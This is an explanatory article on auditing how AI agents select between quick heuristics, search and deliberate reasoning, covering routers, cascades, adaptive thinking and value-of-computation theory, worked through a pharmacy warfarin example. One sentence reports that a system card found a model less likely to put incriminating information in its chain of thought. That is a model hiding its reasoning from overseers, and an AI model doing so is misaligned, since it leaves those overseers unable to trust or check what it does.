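# Auditing an AI agent's choice of which decision procedure to use

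## What is being audited: an agent's choice of how to decide

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as approving a refund, editing a file or ordering a spare part. Most agents today run on large language models. A decision procedure is a way of getting from a case to an action, and an agent usually has several, some quick and cheap, others slow and expensive. A person may choose the procedure in advance, separate software may choose it for each request, or the model may choose it itself. An audit of that choice examines whether each case got the handling it needed at a reasonable cost.

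Most decision procedures in use fall into three families. A heuristic is a rule or learned reflex that takes little computation and relies on a few features of the case. Search means generating and comparing possible actions or plans before acting. Deliberate reasoning means working through the problem at length, step by step, before acting. Language models usually write this reasoning as thinking text before their answer.

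For example, a pharmacy agent might review a patient's repeat prescription for a month's supply of warfarin, a blood thinner. Six days earlier, another doctor prescribed the antibiotic co-trimoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding. With a heuristic, the agent compares the drug, dose and date with the last approved supply, finds nothing unusual and approves the request. With a search procedure, it lists the options (approve, supply one week only, hold the request for a blood test, phone the prescriber), estimates how each would turn out and takes the best. It catches the danger only if its estimates take the antibiotic into account. With deliberate reasoning, it works through the patient's record, connects the antibiotic with the warfarin, notices that the last clotting test predates the antibiotic prescription, and holds the request. This costs far more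 and can still fail, for instance if the agent misreads a date. For a patient with no new medicines, all three procedures would lead to approval, so the extra money would not improve the decision.

The families overlap, since a model can compare options inside its thinking text. For an audit, the important differences between the procedures are how much computation they use and how often they go wrong.

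An agent makes an object-level choice when it decides what to do, such as whether to approve the warfarin, and a meta-level choice when it decides how to decide, such as whether to use the quick rule or the long reasoning. A good choice at one level does not guarantee a good choice at the other. The quick rule can be right about a request that should never have gone to it, and careful reasoning can reach a wrong answer on a request that clearly needed it. Someone who checks only outcomes will count the lucky approval as a success and the sensible escalation (moving a case from a quicker procedure to a more careful one) as a failure. The audit examines the selector, which is whatever makes the meta-level choice.

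### Where the selector sits

The simplest selector is a written rule, such as "reason at length if the patient has started a new medicine in the past month, and otherwise use the quick check." Companies often keep such rules in a gateway, a layer of software between an application and the AI models it calls. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, documents a gateway whose rules can refer to facts about the request, such as the customer's plan. Every change to the rules creates a new version that the operator can roll back. An auditor who has the right version and the facts of the case can rerun the choice and get the same result. TrueFoundry, which sells a competing gateway, describes its rule-based selector as fully deterministic, whereas the result of its model-based alternative depends on the classifier model. But Cloudflare's rules can also include a spending limit. Once traffic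 exceeds it, the gateway switches to a fallback, so two identical requests on the same afternoon may go to different models. To reconstruct that choice, the auditor also needs to know how much had been spent when the request arrived.

A router sends each request to one of several models or modes before any of them has tried it. The best-known example, no longer in use, is the router OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5's system card (the safety document published with a model) described a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on live signals: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and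 measured correctness. After a user reached the usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over. The listed signals do not explicitly include the harm that a wrong answer could do. Two of the three training signals also depend on what the user notices, and a user who never discovers that a quick answer was wrong has no reason to switch.

Most routers make some version of the same calculation. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, write it as a score for each candidate model:

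score = (1 − λ) × estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

The router picks the model with the highest score, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the operator gives to cost. Suppose a strong model has an estimated quality of 0.95 and a cost of 1, and a cheap one has 0.90 and 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the strong model scores 0.755 and the cheap one 0.80, so the cheap one gets the request. With λ at 0.02, the scores are about 0.91 and 0.88, so the strong one gets it. The formula doesn't include the damage from a wrong answer, so a quality gap of 0.05 counts the same for a dinner recipe as for a drug dose, unless the operator adjusts the quality estimate to reflect the stakes or changes λ for certain kinds of request.

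Some commercial routers now try to include it. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) announced a classifier that weighs expected output quality against the cost of tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good trade depends on which tasks account for the difference, which the average success rate doesn't show.

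InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt whether a judgement of stakes survives a long agent session. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who discusses COVID symptoms and then asks "what should I eat?" A router that reads only the last message would treat this as a question about food. If the router reads the whole conversation instead, a long block of code earlier on can outweigh an unrelated follow-up. Retrieving only the most similar earlier messages fails too, since the food question shares few words with the medical ones. TrueFoundry's classifier reads the last user message and the last system or developer message. To compensate for this limited context, TrueFoundry classifies every turn again but never moves a conversation to a weaker model, so an easy follow-up stays with the stronger one. This works only if the classifier recognised the serious turn.

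Routers can leave a good record of what they did. TrueFoundry counts every decision by the tier its classifier picked and the tier that handled the request, which exposes any later override. LiteLLM, another gateway, logs escalated requests with the tier originally picked, "so nothing the router does is invisible". The log shows the routing but not the answer the other model would have given, and without that answer nobody can tell whether the choice made a difference. Users can see even less. According to a help page from the time of GPT-5.5, when ChatGPT's fast mode, Instant, passed a request to the reasoning mode, Thinking, OpenAI did not always display a thinking trace if the reasoning was brief.

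A cascade tries the quick procedure first and passes the case on if the result looks doubtful. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* lists a similar feature, which moves a request up one tier when it gets stuck in a retry loop. Cascades give an auditor more evidence than routers do, because every case has the quick procedure's result on file and escalated cases have a second result to compare with it. Cases that stop at the quick procedure still have only one result. The weak point is the test for doubt. A retry loop is easy to detect, but the quick rule that approves the warfarin returns a clean approval with no loop or error, so a cascade that escalates only on signs of trouble will let it through.

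### The model as its own selector

Adaptive thinking is a model's trained ability to decide whether to reason and for how long. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced a mode of this name, along with an effort setting whose four levels make the model more or less selective about when it reasons. By late 2026 there were five levels. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Steering thinking*, describes effort as "soft guidance". At every level the model decides for each request whether to think, and no level guarantees that it will.

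An agent typically works in a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and continues. According to the guide, the model tends to do most of its thinking right after the user has written something new. When it is only handling a tool result, it may not think at all, even at the two highest levels. Thinking per request also tends to shrink as a conversation grows longer. In the pharmacy, the patient's list of medicines would arrive as a tool result, so the one fact that makes the request dangerous could turn up when the model is less likely to reason about it.

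A response contains a thinking block only if the model thought, and a usage field gives the number of thinking tokens, so an auditor can see whether the model thought and roughly how much. The record doesn't include the reason the model did or didn't think, and when there is no thinking block, the auditor has no reasoning to read. Operators can also use plain-language instructions to change how readily the model thinks. Anthropic's sample instruction for less thinking ends with "When in doubt, respond directly". In a pharmacy, using that instruction would be a safety decision, so the auditor needs the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as well as the effort setting.

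Even where thinking text exists, it may be incomplete. Anthropic returns either a summary or nothing, depending on a display setting, and Google provides summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. The raw text has also become weaker evidence in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

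The leading companies have not converged on one design. OpenAI planned in 2025 to merge GPT-5's two models into one, but in ChatGPT it has since returned much of the choice to the user. In August 2026 it offered paying subscribers a slider for how much thought goes into an answer. On 14 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for its Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* added in October that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" on these plans would not change the level, though ChatGPT could still switch for safety. The slider remained when GPT-6.2 arrived. Automatic thinking is still a setting in the Business plan. According to a later version of the page, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an older model at medium thinking.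 An unlabelled budget rule can therefore still override a person's deliberate choice of procedure.

Developers who build agents on these models face a similar arrangement. OpenAI lets the caller set the reasoning effort and change it mid-conversation, according to *Using GPT-6*. The setting "none" is unavailable for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept it. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* explains that the thinking level sets a maximum depth, which the model treats as a relative guideline. Google Cloud states that developers cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Such a floor prevents the crudest error, which is not reasoning at all, but a model can still think too briefly to find the antibiotic.

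Many agents therefore have more than one selector. A gateway picks the model, a developer's code picks the effort level, and the model decides how to use it. The auditor has to list every selector before judging any of them, because a log from the gateway alone would show that the strong model handled the warfarin request but not that it answered without thinking.

### An example with numbers

The calculations use the pharmacy agent, with invented figures. It reviews 200,000 repeat prescriptions a month and has two procedures. The quick rule costs $0.01 per request and misses (that is, approves) 30% of dangerous requests. Deliberate reasoning costs $1.00 per request and misses 2%. Each miss costs $5,000 on average, including the harm to the patient and its consequences. For simplicity, the miss rates are the same for all kinds of dangerous request, and false alarms cost nothing.

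Some requests carry a warning feature that a computer can check cheaply, such as a recent change in the patient's other medicines.

| | Requests a month | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning feature | 10,000 | 200 | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Without it | 190,000 | 19 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Total | 200,000 | 219 | about 0.11% |

An obvious selector sends the 10,000 requests with the feature to deliberate reasoning and the rest to the quick rule. Three questions about this selector are easy to confuse.

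An investigator looking into a single incident asks whether this choice was right. To judge it fairly, the investigator should consider what the selector could have known at the time. If a request without the feature turns out to have been dangerous, the quick rule was the wrong procedure in hindsight, but it may still have been a reasonable choice when the odds of danger were 1 in 10,000.

The operator, who pays for all 200,000 reviews, wants to know whether the selector is good on average. A single case can't show this, however bad it is, so the operator needs the total cost of reviews and misses over a month and something to compare it with, such as the cost of running one procedure on every request.

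A regulator or a patient is more likely to ask whether the safety-relevant cases are protected, meaning those in which a wrong action could cause serious harm, however easy the case looks. The warfarin request is one, and so are the 19 dangerous requests without the warning feature, all of which this selector sends to a rule that misses three in ten. They make up less than one request in 10,000, so a selector could fail on every one with little effect on its average accuracy. A good answer to the operator's question is therefore not evidence that these cases are protected.

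## Setting the standard: when further thinking is worth its cost

An auditor who says that a request deserved more careful handling needs a standard for how much thinking a request deserves. The usual standard is the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from thinking further, minus the money and time that thinking takes and any harm from the delay. An agent that meets this standard keeps thinking while the value is positive and acts once it isn't.

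### From Good to Russell and Wefald

The idea goes back to 1952, when the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality, according to *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989). Type I rationality means following the rules of decision theory however much time and effort that takes, while Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account as part of the decision. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), in 1968 Good proposed using the idea to control search in chess, and J. E. Matheson independently worked out how to value a computation by how much it improves a decision.

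If further thinking could never hurt, its cost would be the only reason to stop. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them on evidence, and Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes their lore that free information can only help. Someone who learns something new can still act as they had planned, and will switch only if another action now looks better. The lore assumes that the reasoner draws the right conclusions. A language model can reason its way from a right answer to a wrong one, so an auditor has to measure the slower procedure's error rate rather than assume it is lower.

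Horvitz and colleagues applied the idea to urgent medical decisions. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and nobody puts her on a ventilator, she may have a cardiac arrest. If they are not failing, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. Ventilation is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, p*, which depends on how bad the two mistakes are. A program uses a network of 37 linked medical variables to narrow the range in which this probability can lie. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the range halved about every 36 seconds, while a patient who needed the ventilator would be getting worse.

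Their expected value of computation (EVC) compares acting now with acting after more computing:

EVC = (expected value of the best action after computing − expected value of the best action now) − added cost of computing

The program should act as soon as no amount of further computing has a positive EVC. Suppose that the threshold p* is 0.3 and that after 72 seconds the program has narrowed the probability to between 0.40 and 0.65. Every value in that range is above the threshold, so the patient should go on the ventilator, and more computing would only delay treatment. In sample runs, the program could settle which side of the threshold the probability was on well before it finished. Horvitz later built Protos, a system that used information about its own progress to decide when to stop and act (*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, 1990). He found that it can be worth using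 some of the computing to decide how to solve the problem.

Russell and Wefald gave the idea its general form in 1991. As Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, set it out, an agent always has a default action, the one it would take if it had to act now, and a number of computations it could run first. The net value of a computation is

V(S) = [U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

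S is the computation, for instance a minute of step-by-step reasoning. α is the default action, and α_S is the action the agent would take after running S. U measures how good an action's outcome is. TC(|S|) is the time cost, which depends on the length of the computation, |S|. The agent can't know in advance what S will reveal, so it uses the expected value of the bracketed expression. The ideal rule is to run the computation with the highest expected net value, repeat until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then take the default action.

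Treating the loss from delay as a separate term is a simplification. It works if a delay makes every action worse by the same amount. It fails in the ventilator case because waiting harms the patient only if she needs the treatment.

Under this formula, a computation that cannot change the action has no benefit. If every possible result of S leaves the agent with the same action, α_S is the same as α, so the bracket is zero and only the cost remains. Once the pharmacy agent has found the antibiotic and decided to hold the warfarin, working out whether the bleeding risk has doubled or tripled helps only if the answer could change what the agent does. Difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much thought a case deserves, because a hard question may have no bearing on the action, and the right action on a routine-looking request may depend on one fact that the agent hasn't looked up. A router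 that scores requests only for complexity does not estimate the value of further thinking.

### The break-even point in the pharmacy

In the pharmacy, the two procedures differ in how often they miss a dangerous request, so the benefit of deliberate reasoning over the quick rule is

benefit = chance of danger × drop in miss rate × loss from a miss

The miss rate drops by 28 percentage points, from 30% to 2%, and a miss costs $5,000. The benefit is therefore $1,400 multiplied by the chance of danger.

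| | Chance of danger | Benefit | Extra cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning feature | 1 in 50 | $28.00 | $0.99 | $27.01 |
| Without it | 1 in 10,000 | $0.14 | $0.99 | −$0.85 |

Nearly all of this benefit comes from a few requests. Of the 10,000 requests with the warning feature, 9,800 are safe, and both procedures approve them. Of the 200 dangerous ones, the quick rule stops 140 and deliberate reasoning stops 196. The agent pays an extra $9,900 to change 56 decisions, which are worth $280,000 in total.

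Deliberate reasoning breaks even when its benefit equals its extra cost, which happens when the chance that a request is dangerous is 0.99 ÷ 1,400, or about 1 in 1,400. By this threshold, the selector from the example, which reasons at length only about requests with the warning feature, chooses correctly for both groups. It still approves about six dangerous requests a month in the group without the feature. Deliberate reasoning would catch about five of them, at an extra cost of $188,100, or roughly $35,400 each. An operator who values a miss at $5,000 will accept those misses. A regulator may not, and the formula can't be used to decide which of them is right.

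The formula sets the wrong threshold if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the agent values a miss at $50 because someone entered the cost of reissuing a prescription and left out the harm to the patient. The benefit falls to $14 multiplied by the chance of danger, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 14. Requests with the warning feature, at 1 in 50, now fall below the threshold and get the quick rule. Misses in that group rise from 4 a month to 60. The pharmacy saves $9,900 in computing but causes $280,000 of additional harm. The agent values the 56 extra misses at only $2,800, so it records a gain of $7,100. To find this error, an auditor has to go beyond checking the arithmetic and compare the $50 with evidence from outside the agent, such as hospital costs or past claims.

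### The myopic shortcut

A computation can be worth running only because it guides later computations, as when a first check shows whether a second is needed. To value it exactly, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow, which can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald used a shortcut, now usually called myopic or greedy, in which the agent scores each computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

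A variation on the pharmacy example shows where this goes wrong. In it, a warfarin request lacks the warning feature, the quick rule is set aside, and holding a request costs $60 in staff time. The request is dangerous only if a hospital letter mentions an antibiotic that never reached the patient's medicines list and the patient also has no clotting test booked. Each condition is true of 1 request in 100, independently of the other, so both are true of 1 in 10,000. Checking either condition costs $0.10.

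Without any checks, approving the request has an expected loss of $0.50, so the agent approves. If it reads the letter and finds an antibiotic, the chance of danger rises to 1 in 100 and the expected loss to $50, but holding costs $60, so the agent still approves. The same is true if it finds only that no test is booked. Neither check alone can change the action, so each has a net value of −$0.10, and a myopic agent makes neither.

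An agent that plans ahead reads the letter and looks for a test only if the letter mentions an antibiotic. This costs about $0.10 per request on average. In 1 request in 10,000, the agent finds both problems and holds the request, which saves $4,940. The average saving is therefore about $0.49 per request, for a net gain of about $0.39, or nearly $75,000 a month across the 190,000 requests. Long reasoning about these requests would cost more than it saves, so an agent that compares it only with the quick rule would correctly choose the quick rule but miss this better procedure.

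The myopic shortcut can err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule favors thinking further, an optimal agent would think further too. If a selector uses this rule with sound figures, an auditor can accept its decisions to escalate but still needs to check its decisions to stop. They also proved that stopping is right if the myopic rule would also stop in every situation that further thinking could lead to. The pharmacy case fails that test because, once the agent has found the antibiotic in the letter, the second check has an expected benefit of $49.40 and costs only $0.10, so the myopic rule would favor doing it.

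In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald called the assumption behind the shortcut "untenable in general". But their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. So a myopic selector can be a large improvement on a fixed procedure, but it can't be relied on to find a danger that shows up only when the agent puts several facts together, as with the warfarin and the antibiotic.

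### Thinking as a series of choices

Hay and colleagues removed the shortcut by treating thinking itself as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. In each state, the agent either runs another computation at cost c or stops and takes the action that looks best. If it stops after N computations, its score is

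score = expected value of the action that looks best − c × N

An optimal agent is one with the highest possible average score. The average number of computations it performs is provably at most the value of perfect information (the expected gain from knowing the truth before acting) divided by c.

In the original pharmacy example, the quick rule leaves an expected loss of $30 on a request with the warning feature and $0.15 on a request without it. Even perfect information could save no more than these amounts. If each step of reasoning costs $0.10, an optimal agent that starts from the quick rule's answer will average at most 300 further steps on requests with the feature and 1.5 on requests without it. An agent that averages more than this is wasting money, but one that stays below these limits may still be thinking too little.

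The ceiling applies to the average, not to each case. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one-third or two-thirds, each equally likely. It can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. If each simulation takes little enough compute, the agent should continue whenever successes and failures are equal, which can happen repeatedly. Very long runs are rare, but no fixed number of simulations is always enough. So a single case in which the agent used more compute than the decision was worth doesn't prove that the selector is bad, and a hard cap on thinking will sometimes stop the agent when it should continue.

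Some problems have a fixed limit on how many simulations are worth running. Suppose one option has a known chance of success and the agent starts with no idea of the other's. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs c, an optimal agent runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations. At a cost of 0.01 per simulation, the limit is 22.

A checklist may need to change when the agent's options change, because the value of a check depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose an agent has three options: A yields 1.5 or −1.5, B yields 1.75 or 0.25, and C yields a known amount. For A and B the two amounts are equally likely, and finding out which one applies reduces the payoff by 0.2. B looks best, with an average of 1. If C yields 0, finding out about B is useless, because even at its worst B is better than C and A's average. Finding out about A is worth 0.25, since half the time A turns out to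 yield 0.5 more than B's average. If C yields 0.9, the agent can fall back on it when B turns out badly, so finding out about B is worth 0.325, more than the 0.25 that finding out about A is still worth. Similarly, a pharmacy that begins offering one-week supplies should reconsider which checks it makes first, even if the patients and their medicines stay the same.

Exact solutions are rarely practical, so Hay and colleagues also tested an approximation they call blinkered. The agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one action at a time. In a test with 25 options, it clearly beat the other rules, including the myopic one, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. For Go, they used simpler estimates of a simulation's value to guide the first level of the search. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, this version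 won 64% of its games against the standard method.

### Learning the value of thinking

Another approach is to learn the value of computation from practice. In *Learning to select computations* (2018), Callaway, Gul and colleagues noted that the true benefit of thinking further is at least the benefit of doing one more computation and then acting (the myopic estimate), and at most the benefit of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to calculate than the true benefit. Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of these two quantities and the benefit of perfect information about only the facts that the computation concerns, minus a weighted cost. It finds the weights by trying different ones over thousands of practice problems and keeping those that score best.

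In the first experiment, the agent had to decide when to stop thinking. It could run up to 29 simulations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur, and it won a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong. The learned rule came within about 5% of the best possible score at every cost of thinking, and on average scored 20% higher than the myopic rule. In the second experiment the agent chose among two to five options, and in the third it planned a route through a branching tree. The scores below are rewards minus the cost of thinking, averaged over a range of costs. The planning scores are per step of the plan.

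| Rule | Choosing among options | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always think to the limit | 0.20 | −1.74 |

Always thinking to the limit did worst by a wide margin, but that result depends on the penalty for thinking. In the second experiment, the learned rule beat constant thinking only when the penalty was more than 0.0003 points per simulation. Where the penalty is that small relative to the stakes, an operator loses little by having the agent always think, and there is no longer a selector to audit.

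The fourth test was a tornado scenario in which an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, and can run slow weather simulations of one city at a time. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. The learned rule took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, and its choices led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. Deciding how to decide took almost no time here, though in general it raises a problem of regress.

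The tornado figures also show the myopic shortcut failing. Before any simulation, a city has a 10% chance of serious damage. The expected loss is 2 from staying and 1 from evacuating, so the manager evacuates. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance of damage to 5% and the expected loss from staying to exactly 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation is worth nothing by itself. After two reassuring simulations, the chance is about 3.3% and the expected loss 0.67, so it is better to stay. The probability of two reassuring results in a row is about 86%, which makes the pair worth about 0.28, more than a quarter of the loss from evacuating.

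These experiments used small problems in which the agent had an exact model of the possible results of each computation. This acknowledged limitation is serious for agents built on language models, since nobody can list the possible results of another thousand words of reasoning with their probabilities. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies used greedy or approximate solutions or kept to small problems. An auditor therefore can't expect an operator to show that a selector is optimal in this sense. Researchers have also trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation.

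### How people choose between strategies

Human reviewers have the same choice to make. A pharmacist can glance at a repeat prescription or go through the patient's whole record. Lieder and Griffiths proposed in 2017 that people learn to make such choices from experience. According to Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, their model gives each strategy a value that depends on the features of the problem:

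value of a strategy = expected quality of the result − γ × expected time

The factor γ is the value of a unit of time, which the person estimates from their usual gain per unit of time. Suppose a glance takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.80 on average, while a full review takes 20 seconds and gives one worth 0.95. If γ is 0.005 per second, subtracting the value of the time spent leaves 0.85 for the full review and 0.79 for the glance, so the full review is better. On a busy afternoon, with γ at 0.01, the glance is better for the same patient, at 0.78 to 0.75.

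In the model, the person notes the quality of the result and the time taken after each problem, and gradually learns to predict both from the problem's features. If one strategy has worked fifty times and another has failed both times it was tried, someone who always picked the strategy with the best record would never try the second again, even though it may be better for some problems. The model therefore includes some exploration, with the person trying a strategy more often when its value is still uncertain.

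Lieder and Griffiths compared the model with people's choices in several kinds of decision task. It reproduced how those choices depended on the situation, changed with practice and carried over to new problems. In 2022, Callaway and other colleagues published a study of planning that tested a related model. Participants had to click on points in a decision tree to reveal what each was worth, so the researchers could see every step of their planning. People adapted their planning to the environment broadly as the model predicted, but they strongly tended to look at steps in the order they would happen, even when another order would have worked equally well. People therefore select decision procedures sensibly but imperfectly, and an auditor who uses a pharmacist's choices as a benchmark should expect some of them to reflect habit.

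The model relies on people finding out how good each result was. In the pharmacy they often won't, since a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital that never contacts the pharmacy. Even with perfect reporting, people would learn slowly. The quick rule misses 6 in every 1,000 requests with the warning feature, so someone who uses it on 100 such requests has a 55% chance of seeing no miss. An AI selector that learns from outcomes has the same difficulty. A good record over a few hundred cases is weak evidence that the quick procedure is safe for them.

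### What an auditor can ask for

A model that decides for itself whether to think may not have used any probabilities or estimates of harm and expense, but the operator can still state them for each kind of request the agent handles. The auditor should ask the operator for the chance that such a request is dangerous, how often each procedure misses the danger, the loss from a miss, and the slower procedure's extra expense and any harm from its delay, with a source for each figure. The loss figure should include harm to the patient as well as the company's own expenses, and should come from someone who isn't responsible for cutting the computing bill.

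The auditor can use these figures to recalculate every choice and find how wrong each figure would have to be to reverse the choice. The results for the pharmacy, changing one figure at a time, are as follows.

| Stated figure | With the warning feature, deliberation stops paying if | Without it, deliberation starts paying if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger: 1 in 50 with the feature, 1 in 10,000 without | It is below about 1 in 1,400 | It is above about 1 in 1,400 |
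| Loss from a miss: $5,000 | It is below about $177 | It is above about $35,400 |
| Extra cost of deliberation: $0.99 | It is above $28 | It is below $0.14 |
| Drop in miss rate: 28 percentage points | It is below about 1 point | Impossible, even with no misses |

For requests with the warning feature, the figures can be far off without affecting the choice, so the auditor doesn't need to settle whether a miss costs $4,000 or $8,000. The choice for requests without the feature is less secure. It would be wrong if the average miss did $40,000 of harm, or if 1 in 1,000 of those requests were dangerous instead of 1 in 10,000. The operator could easily underestimate that rate, because the estimate may count only the dangerous requests that someone noticed.

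## Deciding how strong a guarantee to ask for

An operator may promise that its agent always picks the best procedure, or only that the agent's selector beat the alternatives in a test. Researchers have proved that no agent can meet the stronger guarantee in general, so an auditor who insists on it will either fail every agent or accept a claim that nobody could back up. The difficulty starts because choosing a procedure can itself take thought, so something has to determine how much thought that choice should get.

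### The regress

The pharmacy agent has to decide whether to approve a request. Before that, it has to decide how long to think about the request, and before that, how long to spend deciding how long to think. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a 1996 survey of economic models, writes the series as P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on:

P: choose the action with the highest payoff

F(P): choose the amount of thinking, T, with the highest expected payoff after subtracting C × T

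C is the cost of one unit of thinking, so F(P) is the problem from the previous section, in which the agent weighs the value of computation. Solving F(P) also takes thought. F(F(P)) accounts for that thought, but solving it takes thought too, and the series never ends.

Conlisk recommends stopping at F(P), because the later problems seem too convoluted. The pharmacy's figures support this. If the check for the warning feature costs $0.001, all 200,000 checks cost $200 a month, so a cheaper way to run them could save at most that much. But Conlisk also notes that an agent that can't solve P may not be able to solve F(P) either, since F(P) is often more complicated. The agent might learn the right amount of thinking from practice, but only if it meets a long run of problems that all call for the same amount. Repeat prescriptions may come close to that, but an office assistant's tasks are too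 varied. Conlisk says that where learning fails, the assumption that people think for the optimal time may be no more than "a compromise of expedience".

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asked whether the series of decisions about how to decide has to go on forever. In his example, an agent can take $100 or choose an option that pays $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. It could choose now, or test the number on a computer first. It may not know how long the test will take, so it could also read a book on algorithms before deciding whether to run it. Each way of resolving one uncertainty introduces another, which the agent could also try to resolve before choosing.

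Lipman proved that this expansion eventually reaches a fixed point, a list of options that includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those options. In general, the construction has to continue beyond an ordinary infinite sequence, because some procedures use computations from every level and so don't appear at any finite level. An ordinary sequence is enough if the number of steps is limited and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. These conditions are plausible for an agent that runs on a real computer and has a deadline.

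The proof assumes that adding options does not change how the agent sees the options it already had. It also limits how much the agent can learn from one computation, although that limit can be infinite. The modeler carries out the construction, so the agent doesn't work through the levels itself. Lipman concludes that one can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the procedure that looks best to it.

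That result is too weak to serve as a guarantee. The proof doesn't show how to construct the list, and the agent's view of its options may be badly wrong. An agent that estimates the loss from a missed danger at $50 instead of $5,000 still chooses what looks best to it. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, which is a reason to test a selector from outside rather than rely on its own estimate of how well it chooses.

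A more practical answer is to make the top level so cheap that its cost hardly matters. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide an agent's time into three parts:

total time = time spent working on the problem + time spent planning that work + time spent dividing the total between the two

Working out a formula in advance keeps the time spent deciding how long to work small and constant. In one model, the quality of the result after t seconds of work is 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the speed of improvement. If each second of delay lowers the value by c, the best time to stop is −ln(c/k)/k. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If c doubles, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02. Once c reaches 0.1, the agent should act immediately. Applying the formula takes 0.01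 seconds, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent should think harder about applying it.

Planning can speed up the work that follows. Suppose an agent needs a result with 90% of full quality. At a speed of 0.1, this takes 23 seconds without planning. If each second of planning adds 0.05 to the speed, the agent finishes soonest by planning for 4.8 seconds and working for 6.8, a total of 11.6 seconds. If each second of planning adds only 0.004, planning takes more time than it saves, so the agent should start work right away.

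To use these formulas, someone has to know how fast results improve, how much harm delay does and how much planning helps. For a language model, the operator would have to estimate all three from past runs, and the estimates could be wrong. An auditor can still ask for a fixed limit on the time and money spent on choosing a procedure, and check the logs to see whether the agent stayed within it.

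### What is provably hard

Some selection problems are too hard to solve exactly even when the agent has all the information it could want. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three of them are NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every instance, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

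Dividing time among several tasks is one of the three. In their example, a newspaper company has until early morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units. With six hours, it should skip those two cities and spend all six on the third, which saves 4 units.

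This problem is hard even if each savings curve consists of straight segments and the company can predict it perfectly. It becomes easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before, because the company can keep giving the next hour to the city where it saves most. A computer can also solve the problem by filling in a table if the time is divided into a modest number of whole steps. Conitzer and Sandholm note that returns usually don't diminish from the start, since many algorithms need a setup phase before they improve anything. Reasoning about a patient can likewise yield nothing until the agent connects two facts.

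The second problem is choosing which options to examine before picking one. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has time for two tests, and the best second test depends on the result of the first. It should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is more likely to be there than gold.

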